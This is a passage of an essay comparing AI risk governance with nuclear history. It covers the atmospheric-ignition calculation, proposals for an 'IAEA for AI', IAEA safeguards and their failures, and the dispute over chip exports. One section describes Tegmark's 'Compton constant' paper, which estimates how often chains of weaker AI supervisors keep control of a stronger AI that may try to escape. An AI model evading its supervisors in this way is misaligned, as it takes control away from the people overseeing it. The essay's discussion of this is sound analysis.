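Russell made a stronger argument in 2019, without using the Rutherford story. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he criticised a report in which AI researchers said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He complained that they gave no reasons and argued that nobody can insure against catastrophe "simply by betting against human ingenuity". He also said that how soon to worry about a danger depends partly on how long the preparations will take. The nuclear timeline supports this point. Physicists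 had discussed atomic energy for nearly forty years, yet fission surprised them, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years after fission was discovered.

Many skeptics, including Gary Marcus, no longer dispute that people could build superintelligent machines, but they do dispute that those machines would kill everyone. Rutherford was wrong about whether people could release nuclear energy, so his mistake has little bearing on what a new technology would do once it existed.

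A later episode in Szilard's life suits the present argument better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell it in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1939, after the discovery of fission, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about the chance of a chain reaction in uranium. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When pressed to explain, he said he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi and Rabi agreed on the number but disagreed about how to respond to it. People now disagree in much the same way when an AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at one in ten.

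### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Physicists joked about destroying the planet long before they could build a bomb. In 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested that the right detonator might set off a wave of atomic disintegration through all matter. In 1922 Francis Aston, who measured the masses of atoms, considered whether an experiment might detonate all the water on earth, but thought the chance too remote to take seriously.

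Edward Teller raised the question in earnest in 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley on bomb design. He asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and start a fire that would spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer went to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men decided that they needed experiments to rule out such a fire. Hans Bethe, soon to head the theory division at Los Alamos, studied the problem and found ignition extremely unlikely.

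About four-fifths of the air is nitrogen. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form magnesium and a fast helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electron volts. But both nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely get close enough to fuse unless the air is extraordinarily hot. For the reaction to spread, the energy from each fusion has to heat the neighbouring air enough to cause more, and the reaction dies out if the hot air loses heat faster than fusion supplies it.

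Most of that energy escapes first. The fast nuclei pass some of it to electrons, which give it off as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away from where it would be needed. Stars avoid this problem because they are so large and dense that radiation takes a very long time to get out.

In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the comparison in a secret report. They divided the rate at which hot air loses energy by the rate at which fusion supplies it, and called the result the safety factor. If it is above one, the fire dies out. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. The safety factor stayed above one at every temperature they considered, though it fell below three at around 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated in the Bulletin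 of the Atomic Scientists that the air around a real bomb reaches about a million degrees, and hardly any nitrogen fuses at that temperature.

The three physicists wrote their report a year after the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before that test, so nobody could strictly rule out ignition. Bethe thought the theory was good enough without the measurement, because it had worked in every experiment on light nuclei at low energies. Even the most unfavourable assumptions left a chain reaction short by many powers of ten. His argument is convincing, because with a gap that wide the conclusion does not depend on the precise reaction rate. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee built an accelerator partly to measure that rate, and found it lower than the 1946 report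 had assumed.

Good physicists could still get calculations like this wrong. The 1954 hydrogen bomb test whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had thought the more common form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. The conclusion that a bomb would not ignite the air was safer because it had a much larger margin for error.

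### Three in a million

The number people usually attach to this story, three in a million, comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton for The American Weekly. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Buck wrote that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less". Three in a million was the most he would accept, and the interview does not give the calculated figure.

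Bethe rejected the number. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan reports Bethe's view that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe calls the whole idea "absolute nonsense". Bethe said Compton kept worrying because he never saw the detailed calculations. Horgan misreports the number as one in three million, which makes the risk look nine times smaller.

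Bethe grew more confident over the years. Soon after the war, Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", and by 1976 he was calling it "simply impossible". But he had a good reason to deny that the three-in-a-million figure came from the physics. The calculation compares energy gained with energy lost, which gives a safety factor rather than a probability. A probability would have to come from judging how likely the people who did the calculation were to have got it wrong.

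Fermi's bet has caused similar confusion. Just before the Trinity test, he jokingly offered to take wagers on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. In 2023 The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* opened with the bet and went on to the extinction statement, though it explained that Bethe had already done the calculations. Bethe, who was at Los Alamos with Fermi, said his own worry was that the bomb would fizzle.

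### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a prominent safety advocate, wants AI companies to calculate the risk of catastrophe, as the bomb's designers did. In a 2025 paper, he and three of his students proposed that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he had himself calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules. The article also repeats the mistaken figure of one in three million for the odds of igniting the air.

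Tegmark is right that a company taking a risk with everyone's life owes the public more than its own confidence that things will go well, but it is hard to find anything to base a calculation on. His paper treats control as a contest in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. He and his students had language models play four games, including a debate and a hunt for flaws hidden in code. They used the scores to estimate how often a chain of supervisors would keep control of an AI stronger by a set margin. The estimates ranged from about one time in ten to about one in two, depending on the game.

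This is a serious attempt at a theory, but nobody knows which of the games, if any, resembles supervising a superintelligence. The games also assume that the stronger player is trying to win, while many skeptics doubt that an AI would try to escape. Teller's group had no such problem, because their equations described the same nitrogen that surrounded the bomb. They also used laws that had worked in other experiments, and they could roughly check their conclusions against the stars. No comparable law links how developers train an AI to the goals it ends up pursuing.

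Other estimates of AI risk depend even more on judgement. Joseph Carlsmith breaks his argument into a chain of premises, which makes it easy to see where someone disagrees, but the probability of each premise is still a matter of opinion. Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten for this century is also a judgement, and it covers extinction and any other AI catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Tegmark's 90 per cent is the risk once highly advanced AI exists, so the two figures do not directly conflict. But neither man could settle the matter by showing the other a calculation, as Bethe quickly did with Teller.

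AI companies could copy the method of the ignition check more easily than the number it supposedly produced. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst about nitrogen and showed that the air still would not burn. A developer could assume the worst about an AI system's goals and try to show that it still lacks the skills to escape. This argument doesn't depend on knowing the system's actual goals, and independent testers can check parts of it. But it stops working as systems become more capable. Similarly, Bethe was satisfied in 1946 that existing bomb designs were safe, but thought a new, detailed study "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved one.

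Skeptics can read the same history as a warning about doomsayers. Physicists imagined the end of the world, checked, and found the fear baseless, yet it persisted for decades. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived it in the Bulletin with Buck's figure as evidence, and physicists had to refute it again. Two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory then calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons, compared with 50 megatons for the largest ever exploded.

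The skeptics' reading is fair about nitrogen, but to apply it to AI they would need a calculation like Bethe's, and they have no more theory to base one on than Tegmark has. Bethe ended his 1946 article by warning that nations might fight a war with atomic weapons before they learned to settle their differences, a danger he considered immeasurably greater than igniting the air. He did not try to calculate the odds of such a war. The risk of losing control of AI is more like the risk of war than the risk of ignition, because it depends on how AI systems and the people who build them will behave.

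## The call for an "IAEA for AI"

A risk that depends on how people behave is hard to calculate, but governments can sometimes reduce it by checking what people are doing. The IAEA has done this for nuclear material since the late 1950s, and since 2023 company heads, diplomats and scholars have asked for an "IAEA for AI". They agree far more on the name than on what the agency should do. Some want inspectors who could stop a company from releasing a dangerous system, while others would settle for a forum where experts agree on how to test one.

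### What each proposal asked for

The first prominent proposal came on 22 May 2023, eight days before the extinction statement. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two of his co-founders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence projects. The agency would oversee only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect their systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help the agency find these projects. The founders also suggested that governments might cap how fast AI could improve each year, with the agency backing the limit. Companies would adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make it law.

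The real IAEA has no such powers over nuclear energy. It publishes safety standards for reactors, but each country decides whether to adopt them, and the agency cannot order a reactor to shut down. OpenAI proposed something closer to a world licensing authority.

António Guterres took up the idea three weeks later. Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* quotes him citing experts who called AI an "existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he admired for combining expertise with some regulatory powers, but that only the UN's member states could create one. They had not done so by November 2026, weeks before the end of his term. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked the Security Council for common baselines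 for the most advanced systems, common ways of checking their risks, and "credible and independent oversight". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports the deadline he wanted for a framework. The UN had a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to give every country a say, but neither could inspect companies. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) records that the Dialogue first met in July 2026.

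Altman returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him saying that the world may need something like the IAEA, especially with the ability to "rapidly respond" as circumstances change. In the same speech, he said that early versions of superintelligence could be only a couple of years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also called for an equivalent of the IAEA.

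In May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led version of the proposed body, with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he suggested building it by linking the US government's AI testing centre with similar institutes abroad. Lehane described the IAEA as setting safety standards to prevent the spread of weapons, which conflates two of the agency's jobs. Its safety standards are meant to prevent accidents, while a separate department checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. A network of testing institutes could write standards, but it would need new legal powers to check on anyone who refused to cooperate.

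Altman gave more details in the Financial Times in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). His forum would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. He named the IAEA as one model, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. He did not say how anyone would enforce the rules.

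Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, noticed that Altman had left out the UN. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would keep a common base of evidence, support standards for testing and incident reports, and help poorer countries build up their own regulators. It would not license every model. They would start with a coalition of willing states because waiting for unanimity would paralyze the effort.

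That September, Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN Secretary-General, told the news agency AFP that the world should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Ms. Ivonne A-Baki* shows that she was an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated a month earlier. A longer version of the AFP story, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), adds that she wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI, but she did not propose an agency. Taken literally, her comparison would mean very little regulation, because no international body regulates the weapons of the nine nuclear states.

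The same month, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify that companies and states complied, and convene governments when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. This is the closest governments have come to endorsing an inspectorate. But *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, had already said that the White House is "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He was open to working with other countries on narrower problems, such as cyberattacks and deepfakes.

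### How the IAEA checks a country's nuclear material

The IAEA calls its system of accounting, monitoring and inspection "safeguards". When a country without nuclear weapons joins the NPT, it signs an agreement with the agency, declares all its nuclear material and hands over the designs of the buildings that hold it. If the country runs a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, the plant's operator keeps a running account of the nuclear material there. At intervals the operator counts and measures all of it on site and sends the agency an itemised list with the type, quantity, form and location of each item.

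Inspectors check the arithmetic and then the plutonium itself. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation they give off and send samples to a laboratory near Vienna. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Together these give inspectors good reason to think that the plutonium they counted in March is still there in June, although neither device measures it.

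The agency then compares all this with information from other sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), which reviews 24 of the agency's tools, sorts the agency's information into three streams: what states report, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Krawec thinks the system works because analysts check each stream against the others. A state can falsify its own books, but making them agree with soil samples and trade records is harder.

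When inspectors find a discrepancy, they ask the country for an explanation, and the cause is often a clerical or measurement error. If they are not satisfied, the agency's head reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can demand more access. If it decides that the country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of the five permanent members vetoes the move. The only penalty the IAEA itself can impose is withdrawing its own help. Akash Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, concludes that enforcement depends on what the great powers want.

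### Measurement error

The agency defines its task in terms of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms, compared with about 6 in the Nagasaki bomb.

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors work out the *material unaccounted for*:

opening stock + additions − shipments − closing stock

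Used fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so a plant that processes 800 tonnes a year, the planned capacity of the one Japan has been building at Rokkasho since 1993, would extract about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium annually. If it starts the year with 500 kilograms in stock and ships 7,900, it should have 600 left. If inspectors find only 560, the missing 40 kilograms would be enough for five bombs, but they may never have existed. A standard error of 1 per cent in measuring the year's plutonium would be 80 kilograms, twice the apparent loss.

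If an agency raised the alarm over every gap of 40 kilograms or more, it would accuse an honest operator about three years in ten. To cut false alarms to one year in twenty, it would have to ignore gaps smaller than about 132 kilograms. Stealing 8 kilograms would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6. A state would have to steal some 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, before the agency had a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft from the accounts. Closing the books every month helps, because less plutonium passes through the plant between checks, but the agency would still have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 22 kilograms.

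This has caused trouble at real plants. In January 2003 Japan reported that a smaller plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than its records implied. A few months later Japan recalculated the figure as 59 kilograms. Nobody found any sign of theft, but nobody could have ruled it out from the accounts alone. At large plants the agency therefore relies heavily on cameras, seals and frequent or continuous inspection.

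### From the Baruch Plan to the NPT

The first plan for international nuclear control went much further than the IAEA, and it failed. In March 1946 a group of advisers to the American government, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, concluded that inspection alone could never work. If countries ran their own uranium mines and plutonium plants, inspectors would always have to guess what each plant was for. The advisers proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work. Any such plant run by a country would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

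Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb and did not want foreigners running its mines. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote achieved nothing because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

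In 2023, OpenAI's founders revived a small part of the 1946 plan by suggesting that governments might set up one project for many of the leading AI efforts to join. Most later proposals have kept the inspectors but dropped joint ownership, an arrangement that Oppenheimer's group thought would fail.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious plan, in which the nuclear powers would give some uranium to a new agency to distribute for peaceful use. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that he wanted to share civilian technology and slow the spread of the bomb, but also to make nuclear technology respectable, draw attention away from weapons and shape the new order in America's favour. The agency opened in 1957 but never became the uranium bank he had proposed, and at first it had the right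 to inspect only what countries had placed under its care.

The NPT changed that by requiring every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The agency settled the terms of the standard agreement in 1971, fourteen years after the agency opened and twenty-six years after Hiroshima. An AI agency that took twenty-six years from the first proposals of 2023 would be ready in 2049, and Altman expects superintelligence long before then.

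People often attribute the IAEA's creation to the shock of Hiroshima, and Wasil relays the argument that AI has had no comparable event to bring governments together. Röhrlich considers the Hiroshima explanation too simple, and the dates support her. The shock was freshest in 1946, when the talks failed. Agreement came after the Soviet Union had its own arsenal and both superpowers saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else. If AI follows the same pattern, a disaster may matter less than Washington and Beijing both deciding that they have more to fear from third parties than from inspectors.

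### What inspectors missed and what they found

The agency's worst failure was in Iraq. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors who visited its declared reactors and fuel about twice a year in the 1980s reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no practical way to look there, because their job was to verify what Iraq had declared. They uncovered the programme and dismantled it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere.

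The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that sign it must also report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mining, enrichment research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium too small to see. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, which makes it much harder for them to repeat what Iraq did. But signing is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline.

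In North Korea, the inspectors did catch the cheating. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples from its laboratory at Yongbyon showed that it had separated plutonium several times over several years, so it probably had more than it declared. When the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced it was leaving the NPT. The agency's Board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze the reactor from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

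Syria almost finished a reactor without the IAEA noticing. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and inspectors first saw the site nine months later, after Syria had cleared the wreckage. They found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Its Board reported Syria to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China opposed any action. Russia later shielded Syria again over chemical weapons, which a different agency inspects. Wasil uses the chemical weapons case to show how one permanent member can block enforcement however good the evidence is.

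Iran has tested both the IAEA's inspections and their enforcement. An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Wasil credits the sanctions that followed with bringing Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and very close inspection, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

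By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Weapons designers prefer around 90 per cent, but the stock already amounted to more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. The inspectors stayed through the war and left in July, after Iran's parliament had suspended cooperation. NEI Magazine judged that the suspension left the agency "effectively blind". In 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that the agency had been unable to enter Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan since the strikes. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, welcomed an accord between Iran and the United States because it recognised the IAEA's role. In UN Geneva's *Iran-US accord* (2026) he calls this "a sound point of departure".

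The IAEA's successes get less attention. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors then compared years of production records with the remaining uranium and concluded that the country had kept nothing back. In March 2003, after more than 200 inspections in Iraq, the agency reported that it had found no sign that Saddam Hussein had revived his nuclear programme. The United States invaded within two weeks, and US investigators later found that the agency had been right. As far as anyone knows, no country has made a bomb from material that inspectors were still monitoring.

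The IAEA is good at tracking the nuclear material it knows about, and since the 1990s it has become better at finding what governments hide. It has never had the power to stop a determined government from developing nuclear weapons, or to stop other governments from going to war over a nuclear programme when they distrust or ignore its findings.

### Promoting a technology while policing it

Many developing countries belong to the IAEA mainly for help with cancer treatment, farming and power, and accept inspections in return. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance* (Law and Ho, 2023) examines this combination of help and inspection. It cites two studies that suggest a risk in copying it. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, and in 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a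 similar pattern for some of the IAEA's own assistance. The studies do not prove that the help caused the programmes, because countries that already want a bomb may also be the ones that ask for help. But knowing how to run a reactor or handle plutonium is useful for both civilian and weapons programmes.

Altman's forum of July 2026 would make the same bargain, offering the technology to those who follow the rules. The bargain should work better for AI in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas a country that has received a reactor keeps it after a quarrel. The company loses this advantage if it hands over the model itself.

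The bargain has always been unequal, because the IAEA polices countries without nuclear weapons with the support of countries that have them. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which open only the civilian sites they choose to offer for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only at particular sites. The IAEA has never been responsible for counting the American or Russian arsenal.

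An AI agency that worked this way would inspect every country except the United States and China, which are home to the companies with the most advanced systems. Chesterman and Hall would begin without them if necessary, and see the main conflict as between governments and private companies. They have a point, because every government is struggling to supervise firms that know more than it does. A coalition of middle powers could also train testers and agree on methods, but it would need permission from the US or Chinese government to inspect a data centre in Texas or Guizhou.

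### What would carry over to AI

Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. For each tool, she asks whether it has a counterpart for AI, how hard that counterpart would be to build, who would agree to it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three tools in detail.

She rates one of them, a database of public information, highly feasible. The IAEA has a database that searches the web for news, company announcements and scientific papers about nuclear activity. It updates twice a day, and analysts remove the irrelevant entries. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some countries tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about uranium exports, and AI companies already publish descriptions of new models and their risks. The companies could add the results of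 attempts to break their safety measures, but this would depend on their willingness.

The inventory list is the tool with a low rating. A company would have to declare every chip, server and cooling system in a data centre to a central authority, which would keep the list confidential. Krawec objects that no authority exists with the power to demand the list, though she does not think declaring the equipment would be technically difficult.

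These ratings are discouraging for anyone who wants a real inspectorate. Nuclear safeguards start from an inventory, which analysts can check against open sources. Krawec finds that a similar check would be easy to build for AI, but that the inventory is out of reach for now. A public database would still be worth having, and satellite images might help, since large data centres are hard to hide. But governments would mostly learn from it what companies had already revealed.

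Röhrlich points out that most nuclear crises were arguments about where the line between peaceful and dangerous use lay, which helps answer the common objection that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI does not. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Even the 8 kilograms in a significant quantity is a convention. In the 1990s two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a competent designer could build a bomb with far less and wanted to cut the figure to about an eighth. Governments kept the old figure and the system continued to operate. In Röhrlich's view, they adopted the checks they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. AI negotiators could also start with an imperfect threshold, though they would have to revise it much more often.

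Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, makes the best case for the agency in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* because he is frank about its limits. Writing during the bombing of Iran, he calls for a body with access to the largest data centres and a reputation for objectivity. Hardly any government wants AI to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, so rivals might accept a few minimum rules. If each could see that the others were following them, none would have to abandon caution for fear of falling behind. He also thinks the supply of computing power would be easier to monitor than the nuclear supply chain, because so few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

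Brundage gives the IAEA too much credit when he says it has helped prevent another accident on the scale of Chernobyl and the diversion of nuclear weapons to terrorists. Fukushima received the same top rating on the international accident scale, although it released much less radioactivity, and the agency does not guard anyone's weapons. His argument needs neither claim, because an agency that could reassure rivals about each other's largest projects would be valuable even if it did nothing else. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release advanced AI.

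Brundage also gives critics their best argument, which he calls the "last mile" problem. Inspectors in Iran could measure enriched uranium, but they could not see whether the government had decided to build a bomb. AI inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but not the thousand largest. They might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its research. The IAEA aims to notice missing plutonium within about a month, because turning it into a weapon would take a few weeks. The 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. But Brundage thinks a dangerous change to an AI system might take hours or even seconds. He hopes AI auditors could watch continuously, as the IAEA's cameras do, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work.

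Altman's wish for a fast-responding agency is therefore the part of the proposal with the least support in nuclear history. The IAEA needed more than three years to report Iran to the Security Council and almost four to report Syria. It does have a centre that quickly passes on information after a nuclear accident, and Wasil thinks an AI version would be useful, but sharing news of an accident is much easier than confronting a government that denies wrongdoing.

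Other critics doubt that an agency could control the spread of AI at all. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls such an agency unlikely for this reason. He may be right about small models that anyone can copy, but OpenAI's original proposal covered only the largest projects.

Wasil aims for less than permanent control. He expects compliance to rise and fall with politics, as it did in Iran, and wants an agreement mainly to buy time for a joint laboratory to learn how to build advanced AI safely. The 2015 deal fits this view, since it held Iran's programme back for several years before collapsing. But a delay helps only if governments make use of it, and those involved did not reach a lasting settlement in that time.

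The biggest obstacle is still that the two leading AI powers would have to let inspectors into the projects they most want to protect. The better precedent for such inspections is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles. Under that treaty, which did not involve the IAEA, each country's inspectors lived outside one of the other's missile factories for years.

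## The quarrel over whether AI chips are like nuclear material

A government that cannot inspect a rival's AI projects can still refuse to sell it the equipment they need. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2026 the heads of two American companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, argued in public over whether governments should treat such chips like nuclear material. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Nvidia is the dominant designer of the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models.

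### What Amodei and Huang said

In January 2026 the Trump administration was letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, in return for a 25 per cent fee on the sales. Amodei called this "crazy" at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

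Amodei explains the remark in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks chips and the tools that make them are the "single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI. China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and he expects AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to arrive within those years. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, whoever leads at that point might stay ahead for good. He does not want the leader to be an authoritarian government that could use AI to repress its own people and conquer others. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he denied that this contradicts his earlier warnings about an AI race. He worries about a race so close that neither country would have any reason to hold back.

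Huang replied in April on the Dwarkesh Podcast. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, put Amodei's line to him, Huang said that comparing AI to anything of the kind "is lunacy". Patel then compared computing power (compute) to enriched uranium, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy". NDTV's *'Lunacy'* merges the two answers, as if Huang had aimed both at Amodei. Amodei likened chips to a finished weapon, which is hard to defend literally, since nobody can destroy a city with chips alone. Patel's comparison to a weapon's ingredient is more serious.

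Huang mainly argued that China already has what it needs. He said an Nvidia product is not enriched uranium, because "it's a chip that they can make themselves". By his figures, China makes 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips and has half the world's AI researchers, and it has so much spare electricity that it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In his view, American restrictions have therefore mostly helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, by giving them a market without foreign competition. He wants the United States to have the best chips first and the most of them, but he also wants developers everywhere to build on American technology.

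Patel asked why, in that case, Chinese companies want to buy from Nvidia. Huang answered that Nvidia's chips are better, which concedes much of Patel's point that any extra computing power helps a developer train a better model and run more copies of it. Patel cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States.

Both men have money at stake. Huang complained to investors in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed" to American companies, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips. Huang told Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "all for the benefit of one company". But Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, so Amodei was attacking the sales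 of one of his company's backers.

### Why people compare chips with uranium

The basic design of an atomic bomb has been public knowledge for decades, but the material is hard to get. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and bomb designers want that share raised to about 90 per cent. Reaching that level takes a plant full of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. A government that controls the material and the machines does not have to keep the physics secret.

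*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the algorithms and data that AI developers also need. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, but two people cannot use the same chip at once. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, turns this into a policy: "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips and the buyer, and would have to report every resale.

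*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the analogy is loose. Training a model does not use up the chips, so a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. This makes smuggling chips more serious in one way, because a smuggled chip can help train one model after another until it wears out, while a stolen kilogram of uranium can go into only one bomb.

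### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium, because nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in only a few places. They overstate the contrast. Uranium ore is fairly common, and North Korea mines its own. Bomb-grade uranium is scarce because enrichment is hard, just as advanced chips are scarce because they are hard to make. The larger difference is the number of items to track. Governments keep most bomb-grade material in a limited number of guarded sites, while chipmakers sell advanced chips by the million to private customers.

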